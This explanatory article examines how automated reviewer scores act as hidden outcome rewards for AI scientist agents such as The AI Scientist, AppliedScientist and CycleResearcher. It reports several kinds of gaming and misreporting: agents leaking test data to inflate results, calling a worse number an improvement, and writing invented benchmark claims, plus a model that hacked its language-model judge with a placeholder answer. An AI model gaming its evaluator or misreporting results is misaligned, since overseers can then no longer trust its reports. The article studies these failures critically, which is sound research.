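# Automated reviewer scores as a hidden outcome reward for AI scientist agents

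## What are outcome rewards, results-blind review and automated reviewers?

An AI scientist agent is a language-model system that carries out a research project, from the first idea to the written paper, with little or no human help. Most of these systems do machine learning research, where the experiments run entirely on a computer. They can write papers faster than people can read them, so developers often use an automated reviewer, a language model that reads a paper and returns a review with numerical scores. Developers use the scores to compare agents, to choose among an agent's papers and, in some cases, to train the agent. The reviewer sees the results as the agent reports them, so its score can reflect how well the agent did the research, how well the research happened to turn out, or both.

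### From idea to paper

Some definitions of research agents are broader than others. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) includes any system that chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research, even one that only proposes ideas. An AI scientist agent goes through every stage. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the steps for their own system, The AI Scientist.

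A person names a subfield of machine learning. The agent proposes directions within it and writes a title, a case for pursuing the idea and a set of experiments for each. It then searches the literature and discards ideas that look too much like existing work. It now has a research plan, which consists of the question, the method and the planned analysis before anyone knows a result.

Next the agent writes the code, runs it, and fixes it when it crashes. After each experiment it takes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and uses them to decide what to run next. The numbers the code outputs are the measured results. In the writing phase, the agent fills in a blank conference template section by section, working from its notes and plots. The numbers and claims in the finished paper are the reported results. These should match the measured results but may not, because a language model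 writes them, and Lu and colleagues list hallucinations and faulty implementations among the system's common failures. The more open-ended version of the system typically takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours per paper.

Later systems involve people even less. *FARS* (2026) describes a publicly deployed system that takes each project from idea to paper without human intervention. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an agent choose the question as well, and all five runs produced a finished paper. AI reviewers that read only those papers judged them at or near the level of a workshop, a smaller and less selective meeting held alongside a large conference.

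Automated review is one of several ways developers could evaluate an AI scientist's work. A table in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists human laboratory experiments as the check on two biomedical systems and tests of numerical consistency as the check on one in computational physics. Those checks take time or suit only certain fields. Sakana AI, which helped build The AI Scientist, says automating review allows evaluation at scale without exhausting human reviewers.

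### What an automated reviewer takes in and returns

The reviewer that Lu and colleagues built receives the paper as a PDF, together with the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. It returns a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence rating, and a decision to accept or reject. It also scores the paper's soundness (whether the methods are right and the evidence supports the claims), presentation (how clear the writing is), and contribution (how much the work matters to the field). Because single reviews vary, the model writes five independently and then acts as an area chair, the senior reviewer who reconciles conflicting opinions at a conference.

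None of these scores is meant to record whether the idea worked. Results can still get into all but the presentation score by a legitimate route. A reviewer cannot say whether evidence supports a claim without looking at the evidence, and a method that beats its rivals will usually look like a bigger contribution than one that ties with them. (Results may get into the presentation score too, since a clear success makes for an easier story, but that would be harder to defend.)

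The PDF is also the only thing this reviewer sees. It does not rerun the code or compare the paper with the experiment's logs. For many systems, an outsider could not do this either. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Lu and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with the real ones at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so a coin flip gets about 50%. The reviewer reached 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which its training data could not have included. The human benchmark, also 66%, comes from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of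 its submissions to two separate committees.

The averages are close, but on the older papers the automated reviewer was much more lenient than the human benchmark. It accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% in the human benchmark, and rejected only 17% of those that the conference had accepted, compared with 52%. The comparison is inexact because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the human and automated figures come from different conferences.

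This test is also limited because conference reviewers read the results before they decide. If they favour papers whose ideas worked, an automated reviewer with the same preference would agree with them more often and so look more accurate.

### Rewarding outcomes and rewarding quality

In the broad sense that matters for AI scientist agents, a reward is a number used to decide which behaviour to reinforce or which output to keep. The most familiar case is reinforcement learning, where a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Selecting outputs by score is a looser case. A developer who has an agent write twenty papers and keeps the highest-scoring one doesn't change the model's weights, but whatever raises the score will be over-represented in the paper they keep. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), the first paper on that system, reviews help select which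 ideas enter an archive that later runs build on.

An outcome reward is one that is higher when the research idea worked than when it did not. Machine learning researchers also use the phrase more broadly, for any reward that depends on a final answer instead of the steps towards it. Every score for a finished paper is an outcome reward in the broader sense, but it is one in the narrower sense only if the reviewer gives higher scores when the idea worked.

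Suppose two agents test whether a new training trick makes an image classifier more accurate. One agent tunes the old method as carefully as the new one, repeats every run ten times with different random seeds, and finds no difference. The other leaves the old method on its default settings, runs each method once, and reports a gain of two percentage points. The careful study shows that the trick probably does little, while the careless one shows almost nothing, because its gain could come from the untuned old method or from chance. A reward for quality favours the careful study, but a pure outcome reward favours the careless one because it reports a gain.

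A real score may well depend on both a study's quality and its result. For example, with invented numbers, a reviewer might give the careful study a 7 and the careless study a 4 on quality alone, but add a bonus to any paper that reports a gain. If only the careless study reports one, a bonus of 4 points puts it ahead, 8 to 7. A bonus of 2 leaves the careful study ahead, 7 to 6, but the careful agent would have earned a 9 if its trick had appeared to work. In training, the agent learns partly from the 2 points it would gain from a favourable result.

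Results should sometimes count. People fund research partly because they want ideas that work, and a null result (one that shows no clear effect) can be uninformative. Button, Bal and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, give the example of a study with 20% statistical power, meaning that it has a one-in-five chance of detecting a real effect. Such a study will probably find nothing whether or not the effect exists. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, also cite a proof that a journal seeking the greatest influence on policy should favour surprising findings. An outcome reward becomes a problem when people read it as a measure of quality, or when the researcher can influence the reported result without having a better idea.

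Researchers can test whether a reviewer is judging quality or outcome by changing only a study's results. They have done this with human reviewers several times. Button and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Mahoney gave referees versions of one manuscript with identical introductions and methods but different results. Referees rated the methods nearly twice as highly when the results were positive.

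EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest for science editors, summarises a larger trial that Emerson and colleagues ran with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. The trial used two versions of a made-up manuscript, one that found a difference between two antibiotic regimens and one that found none. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, 98% of reviewers at one journal recommended publishing the positive version and 71% the no-difference version. At the other journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Reviewers of the positive version also scored the methods section higher, although it was identical in both, and more often overlooked the five errors that the researchers had planted in each version.

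Reviewers' preference for positive results could be justified if those results were a sign of unseen merit in the study. Chopra and colleagues tested a similar idea by showing 480 economists short descriptions of studies, among them a trial of an $8,000 grant for low-income students. The grant raised the graduation rate by 6.6 percentage points in one version and 1.1 in the null version, with a standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of 2.9 points in both. Across the studies, the economists rated the null versions 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and thought them 14 percentage points less likely to be published. In a follow-up, PhD students and early-career researchers rated the null results as far less precise, even though the descriptions gave the same standard error for both, which looks more like an error of reasoning than a sound inference. The descriptions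 were brief and hypothetical, and only 3.4% of the economists invited took part, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real refereeing, but its direction agrees with the two experiments on full manuscripts.

### Publication bias and registered reports

When journals choose papers partly by their results, they create publication bias, a systematic difference between the findings in the literature and the findings of all completed studies. Button and colleagues cite a 1959 count of articles in four journals, which found that 97% of those using significance tests supported the hypothesis under test. A similar analysis in 2010 put the figure for psychology and psychiatry above 92%. Honest testing would be unlikely to produce such high rates, because many studies have too little data to detect even a real effect reliably. Some null results are missing because researchers never submitted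 them, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the file drawer problem. Researchers turn others into positive results by dropping an outlier, switching the outcome measure or trying other analyses until something reaches significance.

Reformers invented registered reports to remove the motive for doing this. In *What's next for Registered Reports?*, Chambers (2019) argues that results are the one part of a study that should stay outside the scientist's control, but also the part that matters most for publishing in prestigious journals. He calls this the results paradox. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains how the format splits peer review into two stages. Before doing the research, authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the plan is good enough, the journal promises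 to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the authors follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. Once the results are in, reviewers check those two conditions and may not reopen the debate about the design. Rosenthal suggested something similar in 1966, but the modern format dates from proposals at two psychology and neuroscience journals in 2012.

Results-blind review is a lighter variant. Authors finish the study as usual, and the journal withholds the results from editors and reviewers until they have judged the rationale and methods. *BMC Psychology* began a trial of this kind in 2016. Authors don't have to wait for approval before they start, but reviewers can no longer improve the study's design. Chambers and Tzavella also acknowledge that authors already know their results, so they may have searched the data for a favourable analysis and then described it as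 the plan. A results-blind reward would likewise not depend on how favourable the results are, though that condition can be understood in more than one way.

### Scores as targets

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) applies it to language-model reviews: once authors write their papers to get high scores, the scores may stop reflecting quality, even if they did at first.

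For human scientists, this pressure works slowly, through publications and careers. *The AI Scientist* estimates that an AI scientist agent can produce hundreds of papers in a week, and an automated reviewer can score each one. The agent also runs the experiments and writes the only account of them that the reviewer reads. If the score determines what the agent learns or which of its papers are kept, it could reward favorable results rather than good research.

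## Where does a reviewer's score act as a reward in AI scientist systems?

The strength of this pressure depends on how developers use the score, which they can do in four main ways. They can train the model on it, which changes the model's weights. They can use it to decide which drafts or runs to keep. They can have the agent revise a paper in response to the review. Or they can use the scores only to compare systems.

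A reviewer's score is a reward in the strict sense only when it is used to train the agent. Using the score to choose or revise papers only exerts selection pressure, because the agent starts its next project with the same weights. An agent that builds on an archive of well-reviewed work, as the first version of The AI Scientist did, falls somewhere in between. Using the score to compare systems doesn't change any paper, but developers will tend to keep the version that scores higher, so the score still puts some pressure on the agent's design.

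### Comparing systems with The AI Scientist

Lu and colleagues built their Automated Reviewer mainly as a measurement tool, and it never changed any model's weights. The AI Scientist prompts existing models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and has no training step.

The reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2025. Lu and colleagues chose it after testing four models on real conference submissions and finding that their standards differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while GPT-4o rejected 88% of those that the conference had accepted. With the basic prompt, a single o4-mini review accepted 45% of the rejected papers. Adding an instruction to reject when uncertain cut that to 18%, but balanced accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%, because the reviewer also rejected more of the papers that the conference had accepted.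 A developer can therefore make the reviewer much stricter or more lenient with little change in its measured accuracy, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same model with the same prompt.

The final reviewer's balanced accuracy of 69% (66% on the 2025 papers) may slightly overstate how well it judges papers. The accepted papers in the test were final versions, which authors had usually improved after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. Some of the reviewer's accuracy could come from distinguishing polished papers from unpolished ones.

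Lu and colleagues kept the reviewer fixed and ran The AI Scientist on models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models wrote higher-scoring papers, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls this a scaling law. Lu and colleagues also gave the agent more computing power by increasing the number of experimental runs per paper. Average scores rose again but stayed at about 4 out of 10 or below.

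Both comparisons rest on few papers. Each model wrote only three or six, all on the same three ideas. In the computing test, Lu and colleagues generated six papers at each budget and reviewed each one five times, then calculated the error bars as if the 30 reviews were independent observations. Repeated reviews of one paper show how much the reviewer's scores vary, but they provide little information about how much papers vary.

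The computing test also has a problem that more papers would not fix. After each stage of experiments, a language model separate from the Automated Reviewer picks the most promising run to build on. A larger budget gives it more runs to pick from, and performance partly guides the search. Some of the gain in scores could therefore come from more favourable results rather than more careful research.

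The reviewer sees only the paper, so it cannot always tell whether the reported results are sound. In one set of language-modelling experiments, Lu and colleagues found that the agent often "cheated" by letting information about later text leak into the prediction task, which made the results look much better than they were. In another paper, the agent described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower was better. A careful reader could catch the second error from the paper alone, but would usually need the code to catch the first.

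### The workshop test

Lu and colleagues also submitted three AI-generated papers to human reviewers, with the organisers' permission, at an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. Two of the papers fell short of the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The third scored above it, with 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues had agreed in advance to withdraw it. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that the workshop never carried out the final meta-review, in which the organisers could still have rejected the paper.

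People, rather than the Automated Reviewer, chose what to submit. For the successful paper, Lu and colleagues started from a pool of 25 ideas, picked one of eight attempts at the experiments, and then picked one of 24 write-ups. For the other two papers, they chose from seven and six write-ups. They checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and tested the idea properly, and that the paper had no obvious formatting faults. They point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, among many others and at a greater total cost. But the test therefore shows the best the system can produce when people select its output, and little about its typical paper. The workshop was also fairly easy to get into, accepting about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

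With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer placed all three papers below the bar for a conference, which matched the team's own view. After Lu and colleagues adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it placed only one above the bar, the one the human reviewers liked. But a reviewer that picked one of the three at random would be right a third of the time.

The successful paper reported a negative result. The agent had added a penalty to a neural network's training, hoping it would help the network handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. The penalty did not improve the network's performance on made-up arithmetic problems, and sometimes made it worse. The reviewers appreciated the analysis of why the idea failed.

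This shows that an AI scientist agent can get a good score without reporting a success, but it is weak evidence that reviewers are indifferent to results. Sakana AI notes that the workshop encourages researchers to study negative outcomes, and the agent's instructions included the workshop's theme. At such a venue, a clear failure is close to a favourable result. A better test would be to send two versions of the same paper, one reporting a success and one a failure, to reviewers with no stated preference.

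The paper also had a flaw that its reviewers had little chance of finding. Lu and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test problems also appeared in the training data, which makes the test a much weaker measure of how well the network handles new problems. The reviewers mainly criticized the motivation for the penalty and the narrow range of experiments, both of which they could judge from the text. Human scores, like automated ones, are unlikely to reflect flaws that can't be seen in the text.

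### Revising a paper until it scores well

An automated reviewer has more influence when the agent reads its reviews and acts on them. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026) tests this on 30 human-written papers, 25 that ICLR had rejected and five that it had narrowly accepted. An agent receives the paper, its code and a review. It can then run new experiments, add comparisons with other methods and rewrite the text, but it may not replace the central idea. An automated reviewer with no memory of the old version reviews the new one, and the agent uses that review in the next round. The five rounds take about nine hours and cost about $65 per paper.

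Vats and colleagues compare the reviewer to a reward model in reinforcement learning, because it determines which weaknesses the agent works on. The comparison is fair, but no weights change. The agent gets a list of criticisms, and everything it learns from them stays in the files for that paper.

The reviewer gave the original papers an average of 5.37 and the best revision of each paper an average of 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. To check that the agent had not just learned to satisfy one reviewer, Vats and colleagues also had the papers scored by Stanford Reviewer, a separate system whose reviews the agent never saw. Its average score rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65 points. They conclude that the papers themselves improved.

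The papers probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much. The gain in the outside reviewer's scores is a little over half the gain in the inside reviewer's. The two reviewers may use the scale differently, or part of the inside reviewer's gain may come from fitting the paper to that reviewer's preferences. The outside reviewer is also a language model and could share some of those preferences.

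Counting only the best revision inflates both figures. If all five revisions were exactly as good as the original, and the reviewer's scores varied at random with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of the five would still beat the original by about 0.6 points on average. That gain would come from selection by score alone, without any improvement in the paper or attempt to game the reviewer. Selection cannot explain the whole increase here, because the average score also rose from round to round.

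Vats and colleagues also tested an agent that received the same general instruction to review its own work every time, instead of a reviewer's feedback, and its scores rose much less. But the reviewer that gave the feedback was the only one that scored the papers in this comparison. An agent that has read a reviewer's complaints has an advantage when that reviewer scores its work, so the comparison can't show whether the larger gains came from better guidance or from knowing what the reviewer looks for.

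Their most useful finding may be that the agent resolved 128 of 150 complaints about execution, such as missing comparisons, weak evidence or unclear writing, but only two of 18 about the idea itself. The unresolved objections look sound, because Vats and colleagues traced the 23 earlier papers that the reviewer cited in them and found that all 23 existed and supported the objection. So more experiments and better writing did not change this reviewer's judgment that an idea was unoriginal. Complaints about evidence are harder to interpret, because the score could rise after either a more careful experiment or one that happened to come out well.

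Some systems use the reviewer's score to decide when the agent should stop resubmitting its paper. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an agent that submits its draft to an automated reviewer, which scores it from 1 to 10. If the score is below a threshold, for example 8, the agent responds to the criticisms and submits again. It continues until the paper reaches the threshold or the agent has used all its allowed rounds.

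This combines revision with selection, which makes the final score a poor measure of the final paper. If a draft that deserves a 7 has a 10% chance of getting a passing 8 by luck, five independent attempts give it a 41% chance of passing. An agent that stops at the first passing score will stop on any lucky review. Having a fresh reviewer score the finished paper once would remove this bias, but not any preferences the two reviewers share.

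### Training on a score

Training on the scores of complete papers seems to be much less common than using them to select or revise papers. The usual example is CycleResearcher (2025). The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes how one model's review scores serve as the reward for another model that writes manuscripts. CycleResearcher is also the only earlier AI scientist system that Vats and colleagues describe as training on a reviewer's scores. Companies may well train on such scores privately.

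Cost is one likely reason. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and each paper with real experiments is expensive to produce. Lu and colleagues put the cost of the simpler version of The AI Scientist at about $10 to $15 per paper. Training on 320 research questions, with eight attempts at each and 15 passes through the list, would require 38,400 papers, or roughly $400,000 to $600,000. A large company could afford that, but most academic groups could not. CycleResearcher avoids much of the expense by not running new experiments while it refines a paper.

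Another way to save money is to reward the idea alone. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figures in that calculation, trained a fairly small language model to propose research ideas. Another model first extracted the research question, without the solution, from each of a set of papers accepted at ICLR and NeurIPS. The model in training sees only the question and writes eight ideas. A panel of language-model judges compares each idea with the original paper and awards 1 if the core method matches and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the ideas that scored above the average for their group of eight.

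Salimi and colleagues saw several kinds of reward hacking, in which the model earned rewards without producing good ideas. Some were crude, such as writing at great length or so vaguely that almost anything would match. In the strangest kind, the model wrote a placeholder, "... the answer part ...", instead of a proposal. The judge had the question and the real paper's abstract, and while reasoning about the answer, it filled in an idea of its own. It then found that this idea matched the abstract well and gave the model full marks.

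This involved no experimental result. The judge could be exploited because it was a language model reading text that the other model controlled, which is also true of an automated reviewer of full papers.

To fix the problem, Salimi and colleagues tested more than 50 versions of the judge on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled, including some of the hacked ones. They cared most about precision, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward. A single judge reached 85%. In the final version, two "analysts" debate the match and an "evaluator" decides. This version gave no false rewards, but its recall was only 30%, meaning it missed most of the ideas that deserved a reward. They accept this because a missed reward slows training, whereas a false one teaches the model something wrong.

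The perfect precision is based on very few cases. The reported recall and accuracy imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas deserved a reward and that the final judge rewarded about 17 of them. Seventeen correct awards are compatible with a true error rate as high as 16%. The judge's designers also chose among its versions using the same 177 ideas, so it would probably do worse on a new set. Training also keeps producing new ideas and reinforces the kinds that the judge wrongly rewards.

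Experts preferred the trained model's ideas. On 30 open research questions from PhD candidates, they gave it an average of 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the original model, and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.93. Feasibility was slightly lower. But to match the computing use of rival systems, Salimi and colleagues had the trained model write ten ideas per question and pick the one it rated most novel. Some of its advantage over the original model could come from that selection rather than from training.

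This reward indirectly favours good experimental results, even though the judges ignore results and compare only methods. Salimi and colleagues chose roughly the top-scoring half of the accepted papers as targets, and human reviewers had read the results before giving those scores. If reviewers favour ideas that worked, the model learns to propose similar ideas. This may be good for someone who wants ideas that work.

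Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, explicitly tie the reward to an outcome by using citations. They took about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and sorted them into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. A language model extracted the research goal and a description of the idea from each paper, with instructions designed to leave out the results. They then trained a reward model to predict the citation class from the goal and the idea.

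The reward model picked the right class 48% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing and 28% for GPT-5 without special training. It was within one class 91% of the time. Kale and colleagues then used its predictions to train an idea generator, with rewards evenly spaced from 0 for the lowest class to 5 for the highest. The generator writes four ideas for each goal. If their rewards are 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0, training makes the first idea more likely and the last less likely, and doesn't adjust the other two.

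As a test, three other language models judged whether each new idea was impactful compared with the idea in the real paper. By majority vote, the share that passed rose from 31% before training to 52% after. The pass rate rose with each judge, but GPT-4.1 passed 82% of the trained model's ideas while GPT-5.1 passed 20%. Nobody carried out the ideas, so these figures measure how promising the ideas look to a language model.

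Citations depend partly on whether an idea worked, and also on fashion and on how well known the authors are. The reward model is given no results, but by learning which kinds of idea went on to be cited, it partly learns which kinds worked. Its score is therefore a prediction of the outcome, averaged over many similar ideas. A clear advantage over scoring a finished paper is that the agent can't raise the reward by rerunning an experiment until it gets a lucky result, because there is no experiment.

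The trained model can still produce made-up results. In one example printed by Kale and colleagues, its proposal for a system to detect fake faces states that the system achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with far fewer labelled examples than earlier methods, although the system existed only as a description. For the same goal, the original model's proposal contained no such claim, and the proposal from the version trained only to imitate real papers mentioned a vague "enhancement". A single example can't establish that the reward caused this, and some results may have remained in the training text after the extraction step. But the reward model receives only the goal and the idea, so it can't check whether a result in the description is real.

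## What does an agent learn when the reviewer's score is its whole reward?

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write machine learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to score them. By design, the writing model made up its experimental results during training and nobody ran the experiments, so its reward could depend only on the text. Weng and colleagues released the work in November 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. Their models are well behind today's, but the case is still useful because the reward depended on little besides the reviewer's score.

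### The reviewer and the writer

Weng and colleagues built CycleReviewer by training Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, on the human reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. CycleReviewer reads a paper and writes several reviews, in order from the harshest simulated reviewer to the most generous. It then writes a senior reviewer's decision. The reviewer score is the average of the simulated reviewers' overall scores, on a scale of 1 to 10.

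Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so Weng and colleagues compared CycleReviewer with human reviewers. For each paper, they set aside one human score and used the average of the others as the target. CycleReviewer's scores were off by 0.92 points on average, and the scores set aside were off by 1.16. Some of that advantage probably comes from averaging, since a mean of several simulated scores varies less than one person's score.

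The reviewer's ability to tell which of two papers is better matters more for training. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in a 70-billion-parameter version of CycleReviewer as part of *DeepReview*, a later project by an overlapping team. It picked the paper with the higher human score 62% of the time for ICLR 2024 and 59% for ICLR 2025, where guessing would get 50%.

The writing model came in three sizes, and most of the published results concern the smallest, with 12 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 12,696 papers accepted by leading conferences. It receives a list of references with their abstracts, then alternates between outlining and writing. It writes the title, abstract, introduction and method before the experiments and results. An abstract usually states the findings, so the model can commit to an outcome before it has described an experiment. It had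 also probably seen few ideas that failed, because all its examples were accepted papers.

### How a score changes the model

For the next phase, Weng and colleagues collected 4,152 recent machine learning papers and kept only their reference lists. The model writes three papers from each list, CycleReviewer scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scored papers form a preference pair. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to write papers like the higher-scored one. The updated model then writes the papers for the next round, and each round uses a third of the lists.

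The training method is SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024). Similar methods compare the model with a frozen earlier copy of itself, but SimPO does without the copy and so needs less memory. It starts by measuring how readily the model would write a given paper:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the reference list, *y* is the paper, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, would write exactly *y* when given *x*. |*y*| is the paper's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Dividing by it keeps long papers from looking improbable merely because they are long. The constant β sets the scale. Although *r* is called a reward in SimPO, it is not the reviewer score.

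Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right]$$

The better-scored paper is *y<sub>w</sub>* and the worse-scored one is *y<sub>l</sub>*. 𝔼 means an average over the training examples, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any number *z* into one between 0 and 1. The margin γ is a positive number that encourages the model to separate the two papers more widely, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains. If γ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2 higher for *y<sub>w</sub>* than for *y<sub>l</sub>*, the part of the loss before λ is about 0.85. Widening the gap to 1.0 cuts it to about 0.47.

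That part of the loss depends only on the gap, so training can reduce the loss by making the worse paper much less likely while the better one also becomes somewhat less likely. Weng and colleagues added the term with λ to prevent this. The term favours a high probability for the better paper, and λ sets its weight. When they removed the term, the model's average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91, lower than before any reinforcement learning, and its papers became repetitive and full of errors.

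Neither formula includes the reviewer score, which only decides which paper is *y<sub>w</sub>*. A paper that wins by a tenth of a point therefore counts as much as one that wins by two points, so CycleReviewer will label many pairs wrongly. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias adds up. If CycleReviewer tends to give higher scores to papers that report large gains, the model will learn to report large gains, which takes no extra work because it makes up the numbers.

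Nobody knows whether the reported gains grew during training, because Weng and colleagues did not measure this. Zhu and colleagues reprint an ICLR review of CycleResearcher in which the reviewer complains that generated abstracts claim to beat the best existing methods without substantial evidence. The model could have learned to make such claims from the accepted papers it imitated, before CycleReviewer had scored anything.

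### Training on the score and selecting by it

The scores below come from CycleReviewer and from human reviewers. The 12-billion-parameter model wrote all the CycleResearcher papers in the table.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 (ICLR 2024 only) |
| All ICLR 2024 submissions | – | 5.5 |
| Human-written preprints | 5.24 | – |
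| CycleResearcher, imitation only | 5.12 | – |
| CycleResearcher, after reinforcement learning | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist (2024 version) | 4.31 | 3.6 |

Most of the model's score came from imitation. Before receiving any reward, the model scored 5.12, close to the average for 955 real preprints. Reinforcement learning added 0.24 points, but only 0.09 without the repeated rounds.

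Nobody had run the experiments in the trained model's papers, but CycleReviewer gave the papers an average of 2.71 out of 4 for soundness, compared with 2.70 for the preprints.

Selecting papers by score raised the average score about seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest, the average score rose by 1.66 points to 7.02, well above that of accepted human papers.

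A small amount of variation in scores is enough to produce such an increase. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If scores had a standard deviation of two-thirds of a point, picking the best of 100 would account for the whole rise. That variation will include both real differences between papers and noise in the reviews.

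### What the human experts thought

Weng and colleagues took the increase as a sign that drawing more samples yields better papers. They also had three experts in natural language processing each review ten papers by CycleResearcher, each chosen this way as the best of 100, and ten by The AI Scientist. The papers carried no author information. The experts followed ICLR's guidelines and were also asked to look critically at the experimental design. They gave CycleResearcher's papers an average score of 4.8, below the average for ICLR submissions.

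CycleReviewer and the human experts may use the scale differently, so the gap between 7.02 and 4.8 doesn't directly measure how far CycleReviewer overrated the papers. Judging by accepted papers, though, human reviewers score more generously than CycleReviewer. CycleReviewer put the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted papers, while the experts' average was 1.6 points below that of accepted papers at ICLR. Correcting for the difference in scale would therefore make the disagreement larger.

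This correction assumes that the three experts score papers much as ICLR's reviewers do. They may have been harsher, since Weng and colleagues asked them to look for flaws. Mixing some human-written papers into each expert's pile would have shown whether they were. The sample is also small, with at most 30 papers per system, and the results have no published error bars.

The experts didn't see any unselected CycleResearcher papers either. If they would have given those papers a 4, selection found better papers, though the improvement was smaller than CycleReviewer's scores suggest. Selection achieved nothing the experts valued if they would have given the unselected papers a 4.8. The experts also never compared papers from before and after reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether it improved them. The contrast is good evidence against trusting the highest scores, but weak evidence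 about whether the 0.24-point gain from training reflects better papers.

The experts preferred CycleResearcher's papers to The AI Scientist's, even though The AI Scientist ran experiments for its papers and CycleResearcher ran none. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CycleResearcher had a hundred attempts at each paper. Still, a system that runs no experiments can get better reviews than one that does, even from human reviewers.

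### A second reviewer as a check

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the writing model might exploit loopholes in the reviewer, for example by repeating patterns that CycleReviewer scores highly. To check for this, they trained a second reviewer on the ICLR reviews held back from the first. It gave CycleResearcher's papers an average of 5.29, nearly the same as CycleReviewer's 5.36. They take this as a sign that the model learned research skills and not just the quirks of one reviewer.

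The test makes it unlikely that the model was exploiting accidents of a single training run. But both reviewers started from Mistral-Large-2, learned from reviews at the same conference and saw only the text of a paper, so they probably share many preferences, including any preference for impressive results. The test also used the model's ordinary papers, not papers picked as the best of 100, where a reviewer's errors can affect the result much more.

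A less closely related reviewer gave much lower scores. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) scored six publicly available CycleResearcher papers with DeepReviewer, the successor that Zhu and colleagues built on a different base model. The average was 3.92. Six papers are too few for a precise estimate and may not be typical, but the drop suggests that agreement between two nearly identical reviewers was too easy a test.

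For future work, Weng and colleagues propose updating the reviewer and the writer together so that the reviewer can detect new tricks. This might help with stock phrases and superficial polish, but it wouldn't help with invented results unless the reviewer also received evidence beyond the paper, such as code or experiment logs.

### Why the results were invented

Weng and colleagues say they invented the results for speed. They wanted to study how a model plans research and writes it up, and they left running experiments to other systems. They produced one paper with real experiments, using The AI Scientist's code and OpenAI's o1-preview model. This cost about $20 and took six hours on one GPU server. Writing three papers for each of the 4,152 reference lists makes 12,456 papers, which at the same rate would cost about $250,000 and take one such server eight and a half years.

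That paper's account is unreliable even though its experiments were real. According to Weng and colleagues, CycleResearcher wrote the abstract before the experiments ran, yet the abstract reports "consistent patterns" across different networks. The paper also states that weight decay, a common way to stop a network from memorising its training data, improved accuracy on new data. The table beside that statement shows that accuracy fell from 1.5% without any such measure to 0.5% with weight decay. The model described a measured result as better than it was, though we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

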